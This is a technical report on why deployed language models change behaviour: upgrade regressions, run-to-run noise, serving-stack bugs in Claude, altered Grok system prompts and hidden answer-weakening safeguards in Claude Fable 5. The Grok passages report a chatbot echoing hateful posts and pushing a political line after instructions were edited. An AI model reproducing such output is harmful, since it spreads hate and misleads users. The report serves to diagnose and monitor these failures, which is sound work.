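| Collection | Questions | Top result only | Top ten results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 3,452 | 28.6–37.5% | 3.9–6.1% |
| HotpotQA | 7,405 | 8.6–10.2% | 1.9–2.4% |
| FiQA (finance) | 648 | 18.0–23.0% | 9.2–12.4% |

The number of passages the assistant reads therefore matters a lot. If it reads only the top result, a clearly better search system can still fail on more than a third of the questions that used to work. However, the two columns cover different sets of questions, because BM25 succeeds on more questions when its top ten results count.

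The measured loss also depends on how success is defined. HotpotQA questions usually need facts from more than one passage. When the researchers required every relevant passage to be in the top ten, the loss on that collection rose from about 2% to between 12.3% and 17.3% of BM25's successes.

Irankhah and Arif adjusted one BM25 setting at a time to see whether any small change would cause similar losses. On Natural Questions, these adjustments lost 20 and 23 of the 1,600 successes, while the neural replacements lost 63 to 97, so most of the losses from the replacements came from the new search method.

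When a new search component misses a relevant passage, the model's answer doesn't always get worse. For the 143 HotpotQA questions that BGE had lost, the researchers gave an open-weight model, Qwen 2.5 7B, the passages from each search component. Switching from BM25's passages to BGE's changed 24 answers from right to wrong. Most of the other answers were already wrong with BM25's passages. The switch also changed 9 answers from right to wrong among 143 comparison questions where both components had found a relevant passage.

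This was a small check with one fairly weak model. A stronger model might have answered more of the questions correctly from the old passages, so the upgrade could have broken more correct answers.

Merging the old and new rankings recovered many of the lost questions but reduced the net gain. On Natural Questions, one merging method cut BGE's losses from 97 questions to 23 and its net gain from 1,177 to 873.

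### Lost ability and changed behaviour

A negative flip shows that an answer got worse, but the model may still be able to produce the right one. This distinction was central to a public argument about GPT-4 in 2023.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In the first version of their test, they showed the models 500 prime numbers and asked whether each was prime. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. The result seemed to confirm many users' suspicion that GPT-4 had got worse.

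In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University objected that every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. They tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, leaving out any with a factor below 30 so that the models couldn't use shortcuts such as checking the last digit. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed that a number was prime, and the June version almost always guessed that it was composite. They concluded that neither version could tell primes from composites and that only the default guess had changed.

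Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers to their own test, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The March version got nearly all the primes and about 70% of the composites right, which looks better than guessing, but it may have recognised mainly the easy composites, those ending in an even digit or a five. These make up about two-thirds of all the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, the range Chen and colleagues sampled. The critics had excluded them.

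Another of their tests gives better evidence about what changed. A number is "happy" if repeatedly adding up the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. The researchers asked the models how many happy numbers there were in a short range, with and without an instruction to think step by step:

| GPT-4 version | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 27.0% | 83.6% |
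| June 2023 | 32.0% | 35.2% |

Without the instruction, the June version did slightly better. With it, the March version wrote out its working, averaging about 2,160 characters, while the June version usually gave only a number. The drop from 83.6% to 35.2% therefore seems to come mostly from the June version not writing out its working. This is a change in behaviour, and the June version might still have been able to do the calculation with a different prompt.

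The programming test had a similar problem. Chen and colleagues gave the models 50 easy problems and sent the output straight to an automatic checker. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, which the checker could not run. Once the researchers removed everything that wasn't code, 70% of the June programs passed, up from 52% in March, so the code itself had improved.

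In an October summary of their criticism, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said they had found no evidence of lost capability, only changed behaviour on certain prompts. They explained the change by saying that a model gains its abilities in pre-training, which is too expensive to repeat, while later fine-tuning is cheap and frequent and can bring out or suppress those abilities. This explanation is useful but incomplete, because fine-tuning can also make a model lose abilities, so a developer has to check whether an ability that seems missing is still there.

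For GPT-5 mini, Yu and colleagues found that exact agreement with UMBRELA on the 2020 collection fell from 60.26% to 38.71%, but the correlation between the model's grades and the human ones barely changed, from 0.550 to 0.544. If a judge marks every passage one grade lower, the correlation stays the same but exact agreement falls sharply. So GPT-5 mini may have distinguished better passages from worse ones about as well, but used the scale differently. If so, adjusting the prompt or converting the grades might recover much of the lost agreement.

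AI as Normal Technology points out that changed behaviour and lost ability can affect users in much the same way. If a shop's software runs code that a model writes, and an upgraded model starts adding formatting marks to that code, the software stops just as completely as it would with bad code. The shop can handle the formatting marks itself. But if the new model has lost the ability to write working code, the shop has to keep the old version or find another model.

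### Flips without an upgrade

A model picks its words partly at random, so some answers flip when the same version answers the same question twice. The rate of these flips is the noise floor, and flips after an upgrade mean little unless compared with it.

If the old version answers a question correctly with probability p and the new one with probability q, and the two attempts are independent, then

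chance of a negative flip = p × (1 − q)

When both attempts use the same version, q equals p. A question the model gets right 90% of the time produces a negative flip in 9% of comparisons, and one it gets right half the time produces one in 25%.

Suppose the old model always answers 700 of the shop's 1,000 questions correctly, always fails on 100, and gets the other 200 right half the time. Its average accuracy is 80%. If the shop runs it twice, it should expect 200 × 0.25 = 50 negative flips. That is 5% of all cases, or about 6.25% of those that were right in the first run, the same rates as in the upgrade example. It should also expect 50 positive flips, whereas the upgrade produced 90. The upgrade's improvement is therefore probably real, but its negative flips might all be due to random variation between runs.

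Yu and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which removes most of this randomness. A hosted model's outputs can still vary because of how the serving stack runs it.

Chen and colleagues measured how often answers changed by chance in one of their tests, a survey of about 1,500 opinion questions. Between the March and June versions of GPT-3.5, 27% of answers changed. Running the March version twice changed 2.8% of its answers, and running the June version twice changed 7.0%. Most of the difference between versions was therefore not due to chance. These figures count any change of answer, since opinion questions have no right answer.

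Such checks are unusual. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) calls the 2.8% and 7.0% figures the closest published counterpart to his own null test, which compares two samples from one unchanged model and should find no difference. If a study without a null test reports that a model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.4% to 0.9% after fine-tuning, readers can't tell whether two runs of the original model would have differed as much.

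Kaplan also argues that an imperfect AI grader can still detect a change, because if it makes the same mistakes before and after, most of them cancel out in the comparison. The grader would miss a change that falls entirely within its blind spots.

### Measuring reliable change

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, looked for real changes in individual questions. His method comes from clinical psychology, where researchers use it to decide whether a patient has changed by more than the error of the test. He asked each model version every question ten times and calculated

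reliable change index = (p_new − p_old) / S

Here p_old and p_new are the shares of the ten answers that were correct, and S is the typical difference that noise alone would produce. To estimate S, he repeatedly split each question's ten answers into two random halves and measured how well the halves agreed across all the questions. A question counts as reliably changed if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

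For the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, S was 0.085. The threshold was therefore 1.96 × 0.085 = 0.167, so the number of correct answers had to change by at least two out of ten. The same was true for the update from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3.

Cacioli tested models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 2,000 multiple-choice questions about physics, law, psychology and economics. Qwen's average accuracy rose from 44.9% to 47.7% after the update. It got reliably better on 306 questions and reliably worse on 254, which together make up 28% of the test. Its results got worse overall in law but improved in the other three subjects. In the Llama update, physics got worse instead.

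The word "reliable" is too strong for some of these questions, because Cacioli used one value of S for every question and noise is much greater when a model is right about half the time. For such a question, two sets of ten answers from an unchanged model would differ by two or more correct answers about 50% of the time. Cacioli calls the method an approximation and reports that using separate values for different levels of difficulty flagged even more changes, but that doesn't remove the problem for questions of medium difficulty.

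The Llama counts are also inconsistent. The paper gives 426 reliably changed questions, but its figures elsewhere for questions that improved or got worse add up to 591.

The Qwen result is more convincing because the changes were so large. On half of the 560 changed questions, the score moved by at least nine answers out of ten, for example from always right to nearly always wrong. Chance almost never produces a swing that large, so about 280 of the 2,000 questions clearly got better or worse.

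Cacioli also shuffled the version labels to see how many changes chance could produce. The number of Qwen questions that got worse did not exceed the chance level. But swapping the labels on whole sets of answers reverses the direction of a change without making it smaller, so this result gives little reason to think the large losses were noise.

He then compared his method with the usual approach, in which each version answers once with the temperature at zero. For the Llama update, 329 questions flipped in one direction or the other, but 83 of them, a quarter, showed no reliable change over ten answers. The single answers also missed 179 of the 425 questions that his method flagged. Some of those 179 may be false alarms from the low threshold, but a model can go from nine correct answers in ten to six without its most likely answer changing. A customer who asked that question would get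 a wrong answer four times as often, but a test with one answer per question would show no flip.

### The rate nobody has measured

No study gives a representative rate at which upgrades break working behaviour in real applications. To estimate one, researchers would need a random sample of the products people use, the requests those products receive, and the upgrades their owners make. They would also need repeated runs and an agreed way to decide which answers are acceptable.

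An average of the rates in these studies would mostly reflect which upgrades the researchers chose, because the studies were not designed to estimate how often upgrades in general break what worked. Yu and colleagues tested one job, grading search results, and Irankhah and Arif tested one component on public question collections. Cacioli's two updates involved small open-weight models. Chen and colleagues chose their tasks partly because the answers were easy to check, and their models are more than three years old.

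It is hard to say whether the published rates are too high or too low for a typical product. Researchers keep the prompt fixed to isolate the effect of the model, while a careful team would revise its prompt for the new version and probably recover some of the losses. Many test questions are also harder than the ones customers ask, and easy questions that both versions always answer correctly add no new errors. On the other hand, tests with one right answer miss changes in tone, length or layout that can also break a product.

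The shop can get a more relevant figure from its own 1,000 questions. With 50 negative flips among 800 formerly correct answers, the margin of error is about 1.7 percentage points, if the questions resemble those its customers ask. The shop should also run the old version twice, because otherwise it can't tell how many of the 50 flips came from the upgrade.

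## How behaviour changes when the model does not

A service can start giving different answers while the model's weights stay the same. Rounding can vary from one request to the next, the serving stack can develop a fault, someone can edit the standing instructions, or the provider can pass the question to another model.

### How identical requests get different answers

A model is nondeterministic when it gives different outputs for the same input. The most familiar cause is sampling, the random draw that picks each token. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the highest-scoring token, so identical requests should get identical answers, but on commercial services they often don't.

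Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He of that AI company published in September 2025, traces the remaining differences to rounding. Computers keep only a fixed number of significant digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

(1,000 + 4) + 4 → 1,000 + 4 → 1,000

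1,000 + (4 + 4) → 1,000 + 8 → 1,010

In the first line, 1,004 rounds down to 1,000 twice, and both fours disappear. In the second, the fours add up to 8, which is large enough to survive the rounding. The exact answer is 1,008. Real chips keep more digits, but a language model adds up thousands of products to get a single intermediate number.

Computing a language model's next token normally involves no step whose result depends on which core of the graphics processor finishes first. Repeating one large matrix multiplication on the same processor gives exactly the same result every time. For language models, Thinking Machines therefore rejects the explanation engineers often give for why the order varies, which is that the processor's many cores work in parallel and may finish in any order.

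To save time, the server groups requests from different customers into batches, and the size of these batches varies. When the batch is large, each core can do all the additions for its own share of the requests. When the batch is small, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores and combines their subtotals. In the example above, one core working alone would get 1,000. If a second core added the two fours separately, the total would be 1,010.

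The online shop can't see how busy the server is, so the variation looks random to the shop. It usually has no visible effect. But if two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from that different token.

Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B-A22B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The 992 answers must have split later into at least 72 versions, because the other eight can account for at most eight of the 80.

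The remedy is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Ordinary software might split a sum of 1,000 terms into four pieces of 250 at one moment and divide it differently at another. The modified software always uses pieces of 256, with the remaining 232 terms in a fourth piece. With this change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

Repeatable answers took longer to produce. In a test with a smaller Qwen model on one graphics processor, the standard software produced 1,000 short answers in 26 seconds. The first repeatable version took 55 seconds. An improved version took 42 seconds, about 60% longer than the standard software, although Thinking Machines had put little effort into making it fast.

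The shop could use this method if it ran an open-weight model itself. It would make tests easier to interpret, because any difference between two runs would have to come from something the shop had changed. It wouldn't make the answers more accurate, and a new chip or a new version of the software could still change them.

Batching also doesn't explain complaints that a model gets worse at busy times. Changes in load can change an answer through rounding differences, but nothing in this mechanism makes worse answers more likely when the server is busy.

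### Lower precision and different hosts

Providers can save memory and time by using fewer bits per number, but this makes rounding coarser. In bf16, a common 16-bit format, the available numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If two tokens have scores of 20.02 and 20.05, both round to 20, and the second token loses its lead. This hardly matters when sampling at a temperature of 1, since the second token's chance against the first falls only from 50.7% to 50%. At a temperature of zero, the software has to break the tie by some other rule and may pick the first token every time.

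Quantization applies the same kind of rounding to the weights. Four bits can represent only 16 values. If these run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. The quantized model therefore has different weights, but a provider may still serve it under the original name. Unlike the errors caused by batching, these errors are the same on every request, so if they make the assistant confuse two return policies, asking again won't help.

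The same open-weight model can behave differently depending on which company hosts it. One host may serve the weights at the precision the developer published, while another quantizes them. Hosts can also differ in their chips, numerical code, default temperature, limits on conversation length, and the markers they put around each message before it reaches the model. A mistake in those markers can make the answers worse even if the weights are intact. A business using the model should therefore test the endpoint it plans to use, since a good result from one host doesn't guarantee the same result from a cheaper one.

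### Three faults in August and September 2025

Differences between hosts can also come from bugs. In August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three bugs in its serving stack, which overlapped in time. The company runs Claude on three kinds of chip and also offers it through Amazon's and Google's cloud services.

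The first bug mistakenly sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming version of the service, which could take in a million tokens at once. These servers gave worse answers to ordinary, shorter requests. From 5 August, the bug affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, which accidentally sent more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of requests.

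Errors in a small share of requests can affect many users. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. If 0.8% of messages were misrouted independently, a user who sent 45 would have a 30% chance of at least one misrouted message. The actual errors clustered because the system tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server, so some people had problems for a whole conversation while others noticed nothing.

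The customer's choice of host mattered too. On Amazon's service, the misrouted share peaked at 0.18%, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004%.

The second bug came from a faulty configuration that Anthropic installed on 25 August on servers with Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English could get an answer with a Thai word in it, and code the model wrote could contain obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

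The third bug had a longer history. Before drawing a token, Claude's software narrows the choice to the most probable ones, which it has to find across many chips. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token was sometimes missing from the list when the temperature was zero. Some steps calculated with 16 bits and others with 32, so they could rank different tokens highest. The engineers added a workaround.

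In late August 2025 the engineers fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, thinking it was no longer needed. The workaround had also been hiding a different fault. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and this method returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. This is an example of what Sculley and colleagues had warned about, that correcting one part of a system can damage another that has come to depend on the error.

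Anthropic confirmed the third bug only for Claude Haiku 3.5 but suspected that it also affected some requests to two other models. It did not report what share of requests the second or third bug affected. It also did not say how much worse the affected answers were, so the total damage is unclear.

Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, and had released changes to small groups first. The tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, such as a stray token. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

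Tests can also miss a fault that affects few requests. Suppose a model normally has an 80% chance of answering each of 1,000 test questions correctly. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server and fail, the expected score falls by only 0.64 percentage points, while chance alone typically moves it by about 1.3 points. A test that doesn't go through the same routing system as customers' requests can't detect the fault at all. Anthropic has since promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on the live service.

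### The Claude Code decline of March and April 2026

Six months later, users again reported that Claude had got worse. This time the faults were in the products built around the model, mainly Claude Code. Businesses that called the model directly through the API were unaffected, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026).

The first change was deliberate. A setting called effort controls how much reasoning Claude writes out before it answers. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium, because the longest reasoning made the program appear frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users could switch back, but most kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible. After complaints that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, Anthropic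 restored the higher default on 7 April.

The second change was a cost-saving measure that contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can use it to choose its next step. On 26 March, Anthropic began to clear old reasoning when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The software should have done this once, but it did it again at every later turn, keeping only the latest part of the reasoning. The model went on editing files with less and less record of why it had started. Users saw it repeat itself, forget things and make odd choices of tools.

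The constant deletions also stopped Claude Code from reusing stored text from previous requests. This made those sessions more expensive, and Anthropic believes it is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. The faulty code had passed reviews by people and by software, and several kinds of automated test. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce inside the company, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

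The third change was an addition to the system prompt. The new Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic told the model to use at most 25 words between actions and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. Later, engineers ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt one at a time, and one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April, four days after introducing it.

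The 3% figure comes from a single test, so it doesn't mean that all of Claude Code's work got 3% worse. But the method is a strong way to find a cause, because the engineers changed one line at a time and kept the model and the test the same.

These dates show why users had trouble describing what was wrong:

| Dates in 2026 | Lower default effort | Lost reasoning | Length instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
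| 4–25 March | Yes | No | No |
| 26 March–6 April | Yes | Yes | No |
| 7–9 April | No | Yes | No |
| 10–15 April | No | No | No |
| 16–19 April | No | No | Yes |

Users had different experiences on the same day. At the beginning of April, someone who had chosen high effort and never left a session idle would have noticed neither fault. Someone who kept the default effort level would have found Claude Code less clever, and someone who returned to a session after a long break would have found it forgetful. People who experienced both faults might have reported either. Taken together, the complaints made it look as if the model itself had got worse.

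Fixing the effort setting on 7 April didn't stop the complaints, because some users still had sessions that lost their reasoning. An engineer could easily have concluded that the setting had never been the problem. The length instruction was then added on the same day Opus 4.7 was released, so anyone who switched models that day got two changes at once.

This kind of fault is hard to see in averages. Suppose 2% of the shop's customers normally complain. If a fault affects one customer in 20 and doubles their complaint rate to 4%, the overall rate rises only to 2.1%. The shop would be more likely to find the fault if it grouped complaints by symptom, date, model and setting. In both of Anthropic's incidents, the early reports were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback.

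### Three changes to Grok's instructions

A single line in a system prompt can do more harm than a 3% drop in a test score. In February 2025, Grok users found an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, the Musk-owned company that makes Grok, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation (Fortune, 2025).

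Euronews (2025) reports that when asked to name the biggest spreader of disinformation on X, Grok first replied that it lacked the data for a definite answer, though it called Musk a notable contender. After xAI removed the instruction, which Euronews checked independently, Grok simply named Musk.

In the second incident, which began on 14 May 2025, Grok replied to users on X with posts about "white genocide" in South Africa, as Newsday (2025) reported. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt, telling Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company had a review process for such changes, but the person had bypassed it, according to the statement in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). xAI promised further checks and began publishing Grok's system prompts, as VentureBeat reported.

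Publishing them did not prevent the third incident. On the night of 7 July, an xAI software update restored obsolete instructions, and Grok produced antisemitic posts and praise for Hitler, sometimes without prompting from users. The update was live for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI, which blamed three passages that told Grok not to fear offending politically correct people, to match the tone and context of a post, and to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. xAI said it identified these passages by experimenting with the instructions, and that they had led Grok to echo hateful posts in the same thread.

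A shop might well tell its assistant to match a customer's tone, and most customers would like the result. But the same instruction could make the assistant rude to someone who was rude first, so the shop needs to test it on angry messages as well as polite ones.

The programmer Simon Willison noticed that the line about offending people was missing from xAI's published prompt history. He called the company's manual publishing process inadequate and suggested that xAI update the public copy automatically. A published prompt is useful to outsiders only if it matches the complete text the model receives, including anything that other software adds.

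xAI supplied the explanations for all three incidents, and outsiders could check only parts of them. If they are right, xAI could correct the behaviour each time by changing text or code, whereas OpenAI had to restore an earlier model after the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

### When another model answers

A provider can also answer a request with a different model from the one the customer chose. Anthropic does this with Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026 as a public version of its restricted model Claude Mythos 5.

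The system switches models for safety reasons. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check whether a request asks for help with certain dangerous subjects. In a post about its biology safeguards, Anthropic explains that when a classifier detects such a request, the system sends it to Claude Opus 5, which knows less about biology and would be less useful to someone with harmful intentions. At launch, the replacement was Opus 4.8. The company accepts the inconvenience to legitimate users because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. On a help page, Anthropic lists offensive cybersecurity as another reason for switching and warns that Fable 5 is not currently suitable for professional biology research, since the classifiers catch a large fraction of questions on subjects such as virology and drug design.

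Many users complained that the classifiers caught harmless requests. Anthropic had said that fewer than 5% of sessions would trigger a switch, according to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*, but the immunologist Derya Unutmaz reported setting off the safeguards with ordinary cancer terminology. A low rate across all users is compatible with a very high rate for an immunologist.

Changes that users could not see caused a sharper dispute. Users were told about the switch for biology and cybersecurity requests, but not when Fable 5 gave deliberately weaker answers to requests about building advanced AI, such as the infrastructure for training large models. Anthropic had disclosed this in the model's system card, a document about its safety and testing, but Fortune (2026) reported that the disclosure was one paragraph in 319 pages. Researchers objected that hidden weakening could distort their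 evaluations and interfere with legitimate work.

Anthropic apologised within days and promised to make the safeguard visible. Press accounts differ on what had been hidden. WinBuzzer (2026) describes a measure against distillation (training one model on another's answers), whereas Fortune and IlSoftware.it describe limits on AI development. Anthropic now treats the two as separate categories, so the hidden measures may have covered both.

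There is a reasonable security argument for hiding a safeguard. An attacker who sees a notice knows that the classifier has caught the request, and can keep rewording it until the notice disappears. WinBuzzer mentions this drawback of visible notices, along with the possibility of more false alarms while the classifiers improve. But the safety case for sending a dangerous question to a weaker model doesn't depend on secrecy, and silent weakening misleads people who have done nothing wrong. A researcher might conclude that a method doesn't work when the safeguard had weakened the model's answer.

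Switching also makes test scores hard to interpret. Suppose Fable 5 gets 90% of a set of questions right and the replacement model gets 70%. If the classifiers send 30% of the questions to the replacement, and those are no harder than the rest, the combined score is 0.70 × 90 + 0.30 × 70 = 84%. This score describes neither model, and it would change if Anthropic adjusted the classifiers, even if both models stayed the same. In *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, DeepLearning.AI reports that even professional testers could not readily tell which model they were testing. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%.

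Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 have a similar system, and customers can choose automatic switching. If a classifier stops an answer partway through, Anthropic charges for the text so far at the rate of the model that wrote it. The shop should therefore record both the model it requested and the model that wrote each answer.

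## Detecting unannounced changes to hosted models

A customer can often detect changes to a hosted model without the provider's help by sending the same requests at different times and comparing the replies. Replies also vary by chance, but several cheap tests can now distinguish this variation from a change in the model. Most of these tests show only that something changed, not whether the answers got worse.

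### The question as a statistical test

Suppose the online shop sends the same question to its assistant's model ten times in March and ten times in June. In March, seven replies begin with "Yes" and three with "You". In June, five begin with each. The model may have changed, or the difference may be due to chance.

Statisticians treat the replies as draws from a probability distribution. If P is the distribution in March and Q the one in June, the shop wants to know whether P = Q. A test measures how much the two sets of replies differ, then calculates the p-value, which is how often an unchanged model would produce a difference at least that large. If the p-value is below a threshold the shop chose beforehand, commonly 5%, the shop concludes that the model has changed.

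Two services are equivalent in this sense only if their output distributions match for every possible prompt. Nobody can try every prompt, so a test that finds no difference is evidence of equivalence only for the prompts it used. The test does not distinguish between causes, because Chauvin and colleagues want to detect any systematic change that could affect an application.

### Log-probability tracking

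Comparing the text of replies is an inefficient way to detect a small change. If the probability of "Yes" fell from 70% to 65%, the shop would need more than a thousand replies on each date to have a good chance of noticing. Some providers also return log probabilities, the natural logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens. With these, a single reply can be enough to detect the shift.

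Log probabilities fluctuate a little between identical requests because of rounding in the serving stack, so the shop can't simply check whether they are equal. The method of Chauvin and colleagues deals with this in four steps:

1. Send a very short prompt several times and request one token of output. They used the letter "x".
2. Average each token's log probability over these requests. If a token is missing from one of the returned lists, use the lowest value on that list, since the true value can't be higher.
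3. Repeat this later, and average the absolute differences between the old and new averages over all n tokens:

   S = (1/n) Σ |old average − new average|

4. Shuffle all the replies into two random groups many times and recalculate S each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which S is at least as large as the real one.

Here is an example with two tokens, four requests on each date and invented numbers:

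| | Log probability of "Hello" | Log probability of "It" |
|---|---|---|
| March | −0.50, −0.52, −0.48, −0.50 | −1.20, −1.17, −1.23, −1.20 |
| March average | −0.50 | −1.20 |
| June | −0.60, −0.62, −0.58, −0.60 | −1.00, −1.03, −0.97, −1.00 |
| June average | −0.60 | −1.00 |

S = (0.10 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.15

There are 70 ways to divide eight replies into two groups of four. Only two of them, the real division and the same one with the labels swapped, give a difference as large as 0.15. Every other division mixes March replies with June replies and brings the averages closer together. The p-value is 2/70, or about 3%, so the shop would conclude that the model had changed.

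To measure the method's accuracy, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned some, deleted weights from others and added random noise to the rest. They compared their method with two others. One compares accuracy on each of 100 algebra questions from MMLU. The other, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed in 2025, compares the text of longer replies to 25 prompts.

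| Method | Accuracy score | Cost per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparing longer replies | 0.670 | $146 |

The accuracy score is the chance that a method rates an altered model as more different from the original than it rates an unaltered copy. Guessing would score 0.5. The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices and one request per prompt every hour.

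Log-probability tracking's small lead in overall accuracy over the algebra questions may be due to chance, because their margins of error overlap. The difference in cost is not due to chance, and log-probability tracking was clearly better at finding small changes. It reliably detected when about one weight in 1,000 was missing, whereas the algebra questions worked only when one in 16 was missing and the longer replies only when half were. It had more trouble detecting LoRA, a popular kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and changes the model much less.

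### Watching 189 endpoints

Because each request costs so little, Chauvin and colleagues could check 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. In this table, one endpoint-year is one endpoint observed for a year:

| Provider | Changes per endpoint-year | Suspected changes | Endpoint-years | Endpoints |
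|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 9 | 4.1 | 14 |
| Lambda | 1.9 | 6 | 3.2 | 18 |
| Azure | 1.3 | 2 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Crusoe | 1.0 | 1 | 1.1 | 4 |
| Nebius | 0.9 | 7 | 8.2 | 36 |
| Chutes | 0.8 | 11 | 13.0 | 71 |
| xAI | 0.4 | 1 | 2.8 | 14 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 6.9 | 19 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| All | 0.86 | 37 | 42.8 | 189 |

Most of the rates are rough. Crusoe's comes from a single change, and DeepSeek's zero is almost uninformative because it covers only about a month of observation. OpenAI's zero is more informative because, by the rule of three, it suggests a true rate below about 0.4 detectable changes per endpoint-year. The OpenAI endpoints included a GPT-4o snapshot dated August 2024, so the result gives some support to the promise that snapshots stay fixed.

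Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, partly because most of the endpoints served such models. But the rates also differed. OpenAI, xAI and Azure together had 3 changes in 11.3 endpoint-years, or about 0.3 per endpoint per year, while the other seven providers had 34 in 31.5, or about 1.1. Choosing an open-weight model therefore doesn't guarantee stability if another company hosts it.

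In June and July 2025, the researchers asked some providers about the changes detected by then. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. No provider in this study confirmed a change, so the changes remain "suspected".

### What the count leaves out

The count probably misses many small changes. To avoid false alarms, Chauvin and colleagues compared each day's replies with the next day's and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and far outside the endpoint's usual range. The shift of 0.15 in the example above would not have counted. The method's success with tiny changes in the laboratory therefore doesn't mean that the field study would have detected them.

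The method also works only where providers return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from more than 60 providers, 164 of the 710 endpoints that answered (23%) returned them. The other 77% might be more or less stable than these.

A detected change does not necessarily mean that anyone was worse off. At one Chutes endpoint, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which probably reflects a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens. Two of the 37 changes appeared at both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model, so there may have been fewer than 37 separate events. The test would also miss a provider making answers shorter at busy times if this did not affect the first token.

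A provider that wanted to hide changes could recognise the monitoring requests and either answer them from the old model or block them. In September 2025, OpenAI began to reject requests for fewer than 16 tokens from GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, though not through its own API. Whatever the reason for it, this rule makes this kind of monitoring more expensive.

### Border inputs

A newer method needs only the text of the replies. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for border inputs, which are prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the reply. Even at temperature zero, rounding then causes identical requests to get different first tokens. A small change to the weights can break the tie, and the model then always gives the same first token.

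Low temperatures help because the formula for token probabilities divides each token's score by the temperature, which magnifies small differences. Suppose two tokens are tied, and a change to the model puts one ahead by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, its probability rises from 50% to only 50.25%, too little to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%. If the tokens were never close to a tie, a small change has no visible effect at low temperature, because the same token has nearly all the probability before and after.

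Border inputs are easy to find. The researchers send many one-token prompts three times each and keep those that get more than one answer. They then send each chosen prompt another 50 times to establish a baseline. Each later check sends five prompts three times each, for a total of 15 requests.

A single prompt is unreliable with so few requests. If two tokens are equally likely, three replies in a row will be the same 25% of the time even though nothing has changed. All five prompts would give three identical replies only about 0.1% of the time.

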